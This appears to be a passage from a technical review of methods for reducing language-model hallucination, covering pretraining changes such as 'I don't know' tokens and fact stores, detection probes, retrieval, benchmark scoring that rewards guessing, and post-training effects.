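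The method also depends on earlier post-training, because it needs a good post-trained model to judge the new model's attempts. Large developers already have one, so this isn't much of an obstacle for them. The real continuation gives the judge some facts it may lack, but when an attempt departs from that reference, the judge has to rely on what it learned in its own training and can pass factual errors on to the new model.

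### Does continued training count as pretraining?

Liu and colleagues applied PretrainRL to models that had already finished pretraining, although they write that it integrates reinforcement learning "into the pretraining phase" and their title places the remedy "at the Beginning". The model in Tan and colleagues' factuality experiments had also finished pretraining. Whether these methods count as pretraining is partly a matter of labels, which don't matter to someone who only wants a more factual base model. Both methods come before a base model becomes an assistant, and they could fit in the midtraining phase that many developers now have.

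PretrainRL starts from a finished base model, which weakens the claim that these methods prevent hallucinations instead of correcting them. The model has already learned its popular wrong answers, and PretrainRL searches the model to find them, so it is still correcting errors, only earlier than usual. One of Liu and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the timing isn't very important. When they applied PretrainRL to the version of Qwen3-4B already trained as an assistant, its accuracy on PopQA rose by 22.5 points, from 10.7% to 33.2%. The base model gained 24.6 points. They conclude that base models leave more room for learning, but a difference of two points is a weak reason to move the method out of post-training.

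Neither group post-trained its more factual base model. People would use the post-trained version, so the practical case for intervening during pretraining depends on the assumption that the gains survive post-training.

Tan and colleagues trained some models from scratch, for 21,000 steps, but to make them safer rather than more factual. These runs used a simpler procedure. The model being trained wrote one continuation, another model rewrote the original text where necessary to make it safe, and the judge chose between the candidates. The first model then learned from the chosen text with the ordinary loss. Early on, the judge mostly chose the rewritten text because the untrained model's continuations were poor. As the model improved, the judge chose its continuations more often.

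The average safety score rose from 85.2 with ordinary pretraining to 97.5. But pretraining on the rewritten text with no judge reached 96.7, so nearly all of that gain came from better data. The judge had a larger effect on writing quality. Continuations from the best model trained with a judge beat the original Llama model's 32% of the time, compared with 1–2% for models trained without one. If the same pattern held for factuality, rewriting false sentences before training would give most of the improvement with much less compute. Nobody has published that comparison for factuality, and the safety result may not carry over, because a model can't recognise a wrong birthday from its wording as it can an insult.

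Other work suggests that rewards can be useful before pretraining ends. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to snapshots from different points in training. Reinforcement learning became effective very early and left the model's general abilities essentially unchanged, whereas training on example answers weakened them. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2026) rewards a model for correctly predicting the next segment of ordinary text after reasoning about it, and reports a gain of 4.6% from continued pretraining of Qwen3-8B. However, Bansal and colleagues measured reasoning, where a model can often work out the right answer and earn the reward. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact it hasn't learned, and early in pretraining it has learned almost none.

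Larger runs have also moved towards reasoning. In the current version of their paper, from November 2026, Tan and colleagues insert written-out thoughts into the training text of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then reward thoughts that help to predict the text that follows. After post-training, the model averaged 38% on five mathematics and science tests, compared with 12% for a model that had skipped this phase. They have not repeated the factuality experiment at that size. Their newest addition trains a model to criticise its own answer and judge whether it is right. On types of questions the model hadn't trained on, withholding the 10% of answers it was least certain about raised the accuracy of the rest by about 5 points on average.

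## Can pretraining teach a model to abstain or to look facts up?

Better data and factual rewards are meant to help a model answer more questions correctly from its weights. But no model can store every fact in its weights, so a developer can also train it to say "I don't know" or look up the answer in an external database when a fact is missing.

Ordinary pretraining doesn't seem to teach a model to express uncertainty, even when its predictions show signs of ignorance. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small base models on real and invented history. GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 2.5 times as high on the invented events as on the real ones. Yet the model was no more likely to write "I don't know" or "perhaps" when the researchers asked about things outside its training data. A model trained on classical Chinese expressed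 uncertainty in 8.3% of its answers on familiar material and in only 3.5% on unfamiliar material. Its training texts often used phrases like "This foolish minister does not know" as a courtesy. The models were old and the questions few, but the results are what we would expect if a model learns how often writers express uncertainty, regardless of what information the model itself lacks.

### A token for "I don't know"

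The "I don't know" token of Cohen and colleagues, or IDK token for short, gives a model a way to report its doubt. Training uses ordinary text, with no labels for what the model knows. At each position, the program compares the model's favourite next token with the real one. If they differ, a share λ of the training target moves from the real token to the IDK token:

λ = ½ × (1 − p(right) / p(favourite))

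loss = −(1 − λ) ln p(right) − λ ln p(IDK).

In the "Paris is the capital of" example, suppose the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.60, "France" 0.15 and the IDK token 0.01. Then λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.15/0.60), or 0.375. The ordinary penalty is −ln 0.15, or 1.90, and the new one is 0.625 × 1.90 + 0.375 × 4.61, or 2.91. If 0.20 of the probability moves from "Germany" to the IDK token and λ stays the same, the new penalty falls to 1.77. The ordinary penalty stays at 1.90 because it depends only on the probability of "France". Training with the new penalty therefore shifts probability from the wrong answer to the IDK token, while still raising the probability of "France".

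When the model's favourite is right, λ is zero. The model then pays the ordinary penalty plus −ln(1 − p(IDK)), which discourages needless doubt.

Because of the factor of ½, the target for a single word never gives the IDK token more probability than the right word. The token can still become the most likely output when the model can't distinguish similar cases. Across biographies of people whose birthdays the model hasn't learned, the right date varies but the IDK token stays the same. If the token gets half of the target each time, each of the 365 dates gets about 0.14% on average. A model that learns these targets no longer matches its corpus, which never contains the token, so the lower bound on errors for calibrated models doesn't apply to it.

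### What the token gained and cost

Cohen and colleagues applied this loss to Mistral 7B, to Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and to BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They trained Mistral on text from The Pile, then had it complete factual sentences from five datasets. The figures below are percentages of all questions, and those for wrong answers are calculated from the published precision and recall.

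| Dataset | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 48.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 | 16.5 |
| T-REx | 71.2 | 65.5 | 28.8 | 8.5 |
| SQuAD | 45.8 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 19.7 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 20.5 | 64.5 | 5.7 |

Wrong answers fell by more than half on every dataset. Cohen and colleagues describe the loss of knowledge as small. That is fair for SQuAD and TriviaQA, but on PopQA, where most questions are about obscure subjects, the model lost 42% of its right answers.

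None of the improvement comes from new facts, since Mistral's accuracy barely changed when it trained on the same text with the ordinary loss. The original model also already had much of the information needed to decide when to abstain. The researchers tried a post hoc method in which the original model answers several times and abstains unless more than half of the answers agree in meaning. This method kept about as many right answers as the IDK token did, and left 9.3% wrong on PopQA and 24.1% on TriviaQA. The token did somewhat better and doesn't need repeated answers.

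The IDK token is less convenient in long texts, where it is likely to appear somewhere. Cohen and colleagues ignored it in their summarisation tests. The summaries were almost as good as the original model's, but the test doesn't show how a chatbot should handle uncertainty in the middle of a paragraph.

Training was also fragile. Without the cap on λ and the penalty for needless IDK predictions, the model learned to predict the IDK token everywhere. Even with both safeguards, training failed for the two smallest Pythia models. They initially gave the new token a probability so close to zero that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous. At the worst point, the 160-million-parameter model got no predictions right. This rounding problem shouldn't arise in training from scratch, where all tokens start with roughly equal probabilities, but the model might still learn to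 predict IDK everywhere.

Cohen and colleagues suggested training a model from scratch with such a token as a next step, but no later work seems to have done so. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reviews ways to teach abstention and lists one other method that uses a special rejection token, by Huang and colleagues. It classes both that method and Cohen's as fine-tuning.

### Does abstaining solve the problem or hide it?

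Liu and colleagues object that models trained to abstain can become "lazy" and say "I don't know" too often, and that abstention conceals hallucinations without resolving them. Kalai and colleagues regard abstaining as the right response to uncertainty. The PopQA results partly support both views. The model lost 42% of its right answers, which is a large loss, and learned nothing new. But it also dropped 91% of its wrong answers, and it abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Had it abstained on equally many questions at random, it would have got about 9% right and 17% wrong, instead of 20.5% and 5.7%.

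Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a falsehood does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. On PopQA, the original model scores 35.5 − 64.5c and the trained one 20.5 − 5.7c, so the trained model scores higher once c exceeds about a quarter. On the other four datasets, the break-even value of c is 0.28 or lower. Someone asking about a drug dose would surely set c far higher than that, but someone looking for a film title to check online might not.

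PretrainRL's results can't settle the argument, because none of its four metrics gives any credit for abstaining. On PopQA, it left Qwen3-4B with more right answers than Mistral gave with the IDK token, but about eleven times as many wrong ones. (This is only a rough comparison, because the models and the wording of the questions differ, and Qwen3-4B had practised the questions.)

A better test would count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for both kinds of training, using the same model and questions it hasn't been trained on. Liu and colleagues' view would gain support if models trained to abstain declined many questions they would otherwise get right, or if learning more facts removed just as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues' view would gain support if wrong answers fell sharply while right ones held steady, as they did on TriviaQA. Questions about invented concepts,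 like those in PhantomBench, also favour this view.

### Pretraining on text without names

Cohen's next project, *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026), changed pretraining from the start. The researchers used software to replace the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with numbered placeholders, then trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on the resulting text. A model can't learn where Marie Curie was born if her name never appears. Although the software missed about 10–13% of names and the researchers left dates and numbers in place, the models could recall almost no facts without help.

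This training was meant to make models rely on documents found by a search program. When someone asks a question, the same software hides the names in the question and the documents, then restores them in the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 44.9% with retrieved passages, compared with 35.7% for a matched ordinary model. It abstained on 19% of questions, compared with 11% for the ordinary model.

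This is some of the best evidence that a change to pretraining can affect when a model abstains, because the two models differed only in their treatment of names. But both were fine-tuned on each benchmark, so the abstention doesn't come from pretraining alone. The design also means that the model doesn't answer from memory at all.

### Learning to write a query

Two earlier systems, Google's REALM (2020) and DeepMind's RETRO (2022), retrieved passages from a large text collection during pretraining. But their loss still included the facts themselves, so training encouraged the models to memorise them.

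Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) removed most of that reason in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (they later changed "large memory" to "limited memory"). Their program inserts a database lookup into the training text just before each fact. In "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", for example, it inserts a query for Napoleon's birth date and the value the database returns before the date. The loss covers the query and the original sentence but not the returned value.

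The model therefore learns to look up the date and then copy it. Without the lookup, a model that hadn't memorised Napoleon's birthday would give each day of the year a probability of about 1/365, for a penalty of 5.9. Once the lookup returns the date, the model can predict it with almost no penalty, so memorising it would bring little further benefit.

Zhao and colleagues prepared the data by having GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then training a smaller model on these examples to mark the rest of a 3-billion-token Wikipedia corpus. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts. They then trained four models of 124 million to 382 million parameters from scratch, along with an ordinary version of each for comparison.

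The largest model's FActScore on biographies was 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary version. Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large, scored 34.0%. The biographies contained about as many claims as before, so vaguer writing doesn't explain the gain. Scores on tests of general language understanding hardly changed. About two-thirds of the model's claims still lacked support, even though the conditions were favourable: the facts in the database came from Wikipedia, and the researchers nudged the model towards looking facts up.

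When Zhao and colleagues switched off the database, the model's FActScore dropped to 12.8%. Its accuracy on T-REx, which asks a model to complete factual statements, fell from 58.1% to 38.5%, below the ordinary model's 52.0%. So the weights still held a substantial number of facts, though fewer than an ordinary model's.

### Queries without words

Databases of this kind hold only facts that fit a pattern such as "Napoleon, birth date". *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. Its model writes a single marker where it needs a fact, and the model's internal activity at that marker, a list of numbers, serves as the query. A search program finds the stored entry with the most similar numbers and inserts its text.

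To teach the model which numbers to produce, training pairs each fact in a document with a question that it answers. A second loss makes the numbers for the fact's position similar to those for its question and different from those for other questions in the same batch. Forming a query this way took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 29 for a version that wrote out a question in words.

The largest experiment used models with 360 million parameters, trained on 90 billion tokens of educational web text, plus some Wikipedia text at the end. The store held about 240 million entries from Wikipedia. In the table, "Retrieval" means adding four Wikipedia passages to the prompt of a finished model. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

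| Model | SimpleQA Verified | PopQA, rare subjects | TriviaQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary, with retrieval | 15.3 | 33.9 | 42.5 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM, store switched off | 0.5 | 17.3 | 9.2 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM | 21.7 | 50.6 | 36.9 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, with retrieval | 27.8 | 51.8 | 48.8 | 86.5 |

The built-in store helped most with rare subjects, which are hardest to memorise in weights. Simple retrieval did better than the store on TriviaQA and much better on T-REx. So pretraining with a store doesn't clearly replace retrieval, though using both gave the best result in every column.

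Feldman and colleagues point out that their small model's 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. This is weak evidence about which model is more truthful, because the small model could look facts up in a store, while the test is meant to measure what models remember. The score also counts only right answers, which penalises models that abstain, as the related Claude Haiku 4.5 did on most of these questions in Epoch AI's tests. Feldman and colleagues don't report how many of their model's failures were false answers and how many were abstentions.

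*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) builds the extra memory out of parameters instead. Its model fetches a few blocks from a large bank of parameters, depending on the text. Training updates the blocks at the deepest of four levels about 65,000 times less often than the main network, and with more closely related text, which protects rare facts from being overwritten. Performance rose steadily with the size of the bank. But people can't read this memory or correct a single entry in it, as they can with a text store.

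### Deleting and editing facts

If a fact exists only in a store, deleting its entry should remove it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. They taught an existing Llama model with 1 billion parameters to use lookups, then deleted the entries for 5% of the benchmark. A statistical test couldn't distinguish the model's answers about the deleted material from those of a model that had never trained on it, and the model's other abilities didn't suffer. A standard method that retrains the weights to forget did harm those abilities. Feldman and colleagues got a similar result with a model that had used a store since pretraining.

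Both tests are easier than a real request for deletion. The researchers knew which entries to remove, while a store built from web pages may contain the same fact in many places. Deleting an entry also doesn't remove what the weights have memorised. Zhao and colleagues say that changing an entry would update what the model states, which is plausible, but they didn't test this.

### Errors from the store and the query

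Looking facts up in a database can introduce new errors. One of Zhao and colleagues' sample biographies is about the footballer Ko Itakura. The 382-million-parameter model queried the database for the year he joined his club, got back the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", and then wrote "2013". The 176-million-parameter model also retrieved the club's name, but wrote "July 30, 2015". At least one of these dates is false, and the lookup beside it makes it look better supported than it is.

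Feldman and colleagues classified the errors in a sample of 100 of their model's PopQA answers. Of the 45 wrong answers, 32 followed a lookup that returned the wrong information, and 12 came from a missing or misdirected lookup. In the one remaining case, the model retrieved the right fact but failed to use it. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model named Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the question was about Jonathan Kellerman's. When asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, it retrieved information about a cinematographer and a photography magazine.

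Forcing the model to look facts up before every answer helps only partly. Across all 1,399 questions, it corrected 101 answers and made 63 right ones wrong.

False entries are another risk. Feldman and colleagues copy each entry word for word from a source document, so their software can't invent one, but a false web page would still produce a false entry. A developer can trace a false entry to its source and delete the entry, which is an advantage over storing facts in the model's weights.

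Lookup is hardest when the store doesn't contain the fact. A search for the closest entry always finds something, as *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) points out. That system, which adds a store to a finished model, uses a separate component to decide whether to trust the result. If the component accepts a wrong entry, the model repeats it verbatim. Zhao and colleagues return "unknown" when no entry is similar enough, but they never trained their models to respond to it. Feldman and colleagues' model goes back to ordinary prediction, so it guesses from weights that were deliberately trained to hold few facts. An IDK token would be especially useful there, because a failed search is a much clearer sign that the model doesn't know the fact than a spread of probabilities is.

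## How far do detection and correction after training go?

A language model does not look up facts in a store, so it has no failed lookup to show that a fact is missing. Methods applied after training therefore have to use the model's answers or internal activity to estimate when it is likely to be wrong. The developer can then withhold the answer, send the question to a search engine or train the model to abstain.

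### Asking more than once

One way to look for doubt is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Comparing the wording alone would mislead, because a model can state one fact in many ways. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues proposed, therefore groups answers with the same meaning and computes

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. Suppose a model names the target of sotorasib ten times, in different words each time, and means G12C in six answers and G12D in four. Its semantic entropy is about 0.67. If all ten mean G12C, it is zero. An entropy based on the exact wording would be ln 10, or 2.3, in both cases.

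Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a related method that blocks an answer when it has too little support. The program averages three scores: how many of three answers agree (A), how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded (P), and how many of the answer's words appear in the text supplied with the question (C). It blocks the answer if

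S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

is above 0.55. In a test of 50 questions, GPT-4o-mini answered 38% of them when it should have abstained. Blocking lowered this to 20% without losing any of the ten questions that the supplied text did answer.

Seven of the ten remaining errors came from questions whose sources contradicted each other. For each question, the model kept to one source, so its answers agreed with each other and with part of the text. Even with the lowest scores Hintsanen gives for these errors (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26), S is 0.54, just under the cut-off. *Too Consistent to Detect*, by Tan, Sun and colleagues, reports the same weakness on a larger scale.

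Telling GPT-4o-mini to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked better. This removed all the unsupported answers, but the model also declined to answer one in ten answerable questions. The exact rates mean little because the test used so few questions and such old models, but any elaborate detector should have to outperform that instruction.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Asking a model a question ten times takes roughly ten times as much computation as asking once. A probe, which is a small classifier that estimates the risk of error from the model's internal activity, takes less. Some probes need only the question, so a developer can send risky questions to a search engine before the model starts answering.

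*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, June 2026) improved how such probes learn. Earlier probes usually learned from one answer per question, marked right or wrong. But a model that gets a question right in three attempts out of ten has a 70% risk of error, which a single mark can't show. Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled ten answers to each training question and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong. This share is an unbiased estimate of the risk of error, and no other unbiased estimate from the same ten answers varies less.

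Their probe also learns which words of the question matter. If h_j is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at token j, the probe computes

a_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ exp(q·h_k)

risk = σ(w·Σ a_j h_j + b).

Training determines q, w and b. The first line gives each token a weight, and the second turns the weighted average into a probability. An older kind of probe weights all tokens equally, so a name the model has little information about counts no more than "the".

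Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters. Training detectors on error rates instead of single marks raised the AUROC on SQuAD questions from 0.73 to 0.78 for Gemma-4-E2B, but only from 0.852 to 0.857 for Qwen3.5-9B. Detectors that could also examine the finished answer still scored 0.005 to 0.11 higher on SQuAD and up to 0.14 higher on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

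In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, even an AUROC of 0.85 meant giving up more than a quarter of the right answers. The probes may also do worse in ordinary use, where users' questions aren't limited to one dataset. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a separate probe for each model and dataset, and they cite earlier work by Orgad and colleagues in which error detectors trained on one dataset failed to work on others.

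### Looking facts up while answering

Unlike detection, retrieval can supply the missing fact. A program turns the question into a search query, fetches the passages that match best and adds them to the prompt. The model can then copy a birthday from a passage instead of recalling it. This works with an ordinary model and covers events after its training data ends. In the earlier example, the model that named Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics could have found the right city in a news article.

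OpenAI's 2025 charts for its GPT-5 models compare the same model with and without web search. They use FActScore and LongFact, both of which check the individual claims in long answers.

| gpt-5-thinking, hallucination rate | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without browsing | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| With browsing | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Browsing removed nearly three-quarters of the errors on FActScore and less than half on LongFact, where there were few errors to begin with. Across all the models in the charts, FActScore error rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% without browsing and from 1.0% to 5.7% with it, though OpenAI tested two of the models only without browsing.

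These tests suit retrieval because their questions are about well-documented people and subjects. But a search can also return a page on the right topic that doesn't contain the answer, or two pages that disagree. Hintsanen included both situations. Without an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o-mini answered three of the ten questions where the text was on topic but lacked the answer, and all ten where the sources conflicted. So retrieval supplies facts, but the model still needs to abstain when the passages don't settle the question.

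### Developers' figures for 2026

Newer figures are harder to interpret. In *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, Blake (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra cut factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7% on OpenAI's internal tests, at low reasoning effort. This trade article gives the figures second-hand and names neither the test nor the older model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes the model as a step up from GPT-5.6 Terra, so GPT-5.6 Terra is probably the older model. The percentages may come from a hallucination test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses cases that users had flagged.

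If the test does use flagged cases, the fall may exaggerate the improvement. For example, if two equally good models each get their own random 20% of questions wrong, then on the questions that the older model got wrong, its error rate is 100% and the newer one's is 20%. Everyday questions are also easier than ones that users complained about, so if the test uses those, the error rate in ordinary use could well be lower than 16.7%, which Blake treats as the lowest rate that businesses should expect in practice.

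GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the GPT-5.3 version on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance, according to Feedbagel's news summary *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. Inaccurate claims fell by 37.3% in difficult conversations that users had flagged for errors. Without the starting rates, nobody can tell how many errors remain. If OpenAI counted false claims per answer, shorter answers would also have lowered the count.

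Both comparisons are between finished products, and the newer model may have had different pretraining data and post-training, as well as more practice at reasoning. Developers rarely publish the effect of each change, so these figures can't show how much post-training achieves. The browsing charts are more useful in this respect because only web access changed.

### Why guessing pays

Hallucination has persisted despite all these methods, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore never gains by abstaining, however unlikely its guess is to be right. For example, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while abstaining scores zero.

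"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing some hallucination. The paper argues that better hallucination tests would therefore not be enough, because a model that abstained well would look worse on nearly every other leaderboard, giving developers a reason not to release it.

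Their remedy is to put a price on wrong answers and state it in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t. The −ct terms cancel, leaving c > t, so answering is worthwhile only above the stated threshold. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. An early version of the paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.

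The two invented models from the start of this report illustrate the effect. Out of 100 questions, Model A got 40 right, got 10 wrong and abstained on 50, while Model B answered all of them and got 45 right and 55 wrong.

| Threshold | Penalty per wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | −10 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 10 | −120 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −50 | −450 |

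Model A falls below zero in the last row because only 80% of the answers it attempts are right. If it had been given the threshold, it should have abstained on every question and scored zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the threshold stated in the instructions. When the penalty is hidden, a developer has to guess how cautious the model should be, and no single model will suit every test. Stating the penalty lets the same model adjust its caution from question to question. Some national exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have told students about penalties for the same reason.

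The proposal can't give a model the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The calibrated model that Yona and colleagues describe, which has a confidence of 0.6 in every answer, would answer every question at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75. The harm a wrong answer does also varies too much between uses for the argument to establish any particular threshold, and Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds will be somewhat arbitrary.

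Benchmarks have since moved both toward and away from discouraging guesses. The net score on AA-Omniscience favors answering only when a model's confidence is above 0.5, while Epoch AI now encourages guessing on SimpleQA Verified. Both benchmarks test factual recall. Kalai and colleagues mainly wanted to change the general benchmarks that developers compete on, such as SWE-bench, and a new factual test with penalties doesn't do that.

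### Training a finished model to abstain

The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, and training makes each answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose that in eight attempts the model makes one lucky guess, gives six wrong answers and says "I don't know" once. If only the right answer earns a point, the average is 0.125, so training discourages the abstention exactly as much as the wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the average drops to −0.625, and the abstention, which scores 0, is well above it. The lucky guess still gets the largest boost, but lucky guesses are rare, so over many questions training favors abstaining.

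A developer can also teach a model to abstain by example, usually by finding questions it gets wrong, replacing the answers with "I don't know", and training on the result. Choosing the questions is difficult because the model may have learned an answer but failed to produce it on the first try. Training on those questions teaches it to say "I don't know" when it could have answered.

Post-training of this kind probably explains much of why gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini on SimpleQA, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that isolates its effect.

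### How example answers can teach invention

Post-training can also make hallucination worse. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of training a model to answer "When was John Estes born?" with "1987". If Estes didn't appear in the pretraining data, the model can't recall the year, but it can learn to produce a plausible year whenever it is asked about someone it doesn't know.

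The best-known study of this problem, also from 2024, is by Gekhman and colleagues. As Kalai and colleagues summarise it, fine-tuning on new information can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later. A likely reason is that the model first learns how to answer questions, which helps with everything it already knows, and only later memorises the unfamiliar answers. If so, stopping fine-tuning early would be an easy precaution.

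Prerequisite learning, the method from the paper with the Estes example, is more ambitious. It first teaches the model the missing facts, so that the example answers are no longer unfamiliar. These facts are stored in an add-on, a small set of extra parameters trained while the original model stays frozen. With the first add-on in place, a second is trained on the task, such as writing biographies. Because the facts are already available, this training should not teach the second add-on to make things up. The developer then discards the first add-on and keeps the second, so the model has to draw on what it learned in pretraining.

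The facts can be invented. Liu and colleagues made up people, such as Avery Linwood, and trained several versions of the first add-on. One might contain only Linwood's year of birth and another only the birthplace. The second add-on had to write a biography that matched whichever version was in place, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing one biography. To teach abstention, they left out some invented facts or repeated them only a few times, and set the answers to questions about them to "I don't know". Because the people are fictitious, the developer knows for certain which facts the model lacks and won't mislabel a fact as missing when the model merely failed to recall it.

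They report that biographies, medical answers and short answers were more factual than with earlier fine-tuning methods. After they removed the first add-on, the model's reliance on stored facts also carried over from invented people to real ones. The method adds no real-world knowledge but makes better use of what the model learned in pretraining.

### Memorising one's own mistakes

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) describes a different problem with reinforcement learning. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reward usually depends only on the final answer. In the paper's example, a model writes in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then drops the idea and answers correctly. The reward makes the model more likely to produce the whole text, including the sentence about Arizona.

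Depending on the model and dataset, between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false fact. To test whether models remember these false facts, Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, from the Qwen3 and Olmo families, on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets. They extracted false statements from reasoning that had led to right answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement and three other wrong answers as options. Then they measured how much more often the model picked its own false statement after the training step that rewarded it.

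The average rise was 4.83 percentage points. The rise was 0.17 points for false statements that the same models produced on questions outside the training set, which earned no reward. A general change in the models' confidence is therefore unlikely to explain the larger rise. The models also became less likely to abstain on the rewarded falsehoods, by 7.23% on average, and the effect was strongest on the hardest questions.

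Models retained false statements they went on to correct about as well as those they left uncorrected, with a gap of at most 0.18 points. Trying out a wrong idea and abandoning it is useful in mathematics, but it does little good for a question of fact, and each attempt adds another falsehood to the text that the training reinforces.

Accuracy on test questions improved during the same training, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning makes models less factual overall. Picking a falsehood from four wrong options is easier than stating it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution against reading their scores as hallucination rates. But they also found that the falsehoods became more probable as free text. This matters for the grading argument because the errors occur in attempts that end with the right answer. A penalty on wrong final answers wouldn't apply to them, so a developer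 would have to check the reasoning too.

### Do gains from pretraining survive post-training?

If post-training can add falsehoods, it might also undo earlier improvements. It does damage calibration, as the GPT-4 plots showed, so users may not benefit from a base model's well-calibrated confidence. The evidence on whether it also undoes factual gains is indirect, because PretrainRL and Self-Improving Pretraining did not post-train their more factual models.

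In one experiment, Atmakuru and Goyal taught base models the contents of articles and short books through continued pretraining, then post-trained them with example answers and reinforcement learning. Accuracy on test questions about those texts rose by about 9% on average during reinforcement learning, which suggests that facts learned in continued pretraining can survive this stage. But the models also memorised some false statements, and this effect was stronger than on general trivia, at 5.7 points against 4.0. The experiment did not include a second base model trained to hallucinate less, so it does not show whether that advantage would also last.

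### Prevention and correction side by side

Studies measured the effects of the two approaches in different units and on different models. The first three rows below cover changes to pretraining or continued pretraining, and the last two cover methods applied to a finished model.

| Method | Extra work per question | Facts newer than the corpus | A measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" token | None | Can only abstain | Wrong answers on PopQA: 64.5% → 5.7%, with right answers 35.5% → 20.5% |
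| Self-Improving Pretraining | None | No help | False option chosen on TruthfulQA: 78.5% → 72.3% |
| Pretraining with a fact store | Lookups | Covered if someone updates the store | Right answers on PopQA's rare subjects: 18.9% → 50.6% |
| Blocking poorly supported answers | Several extra answers | Can only abstain | Unsupported answers by GPT-4o-mini: 38% → 20% |
| Web search | A search and a longer prompt | Covered | gpt-5-thinking's FActScore errors: 3.7% → 1.0% |

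The methods can't be fairly ranked by the last column, because a model that starts with 64.5% wrong answers has far more room to improve than one that starts with 3.7% wrong claims. Lamba and colleagues set out to compare the effectiveness and cost of prevention and mitigation in their survey, but pooling results from separate papers doesn't remove this problem. They also kept only 30 of 157 candidate papers, and dropped 58 because they couldn't get the full text.

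Two experiments described earlier compare the approaches on the same questions. Cohen and colleagues' token did only somewhat better than asking the original model several times, so most of the benefit was available without changing the training, though it took more computation per question. In Feldman and colleagues' tests, neither a built-in fact store nor ordinary retrieval was clearly better, and combining them worked best.

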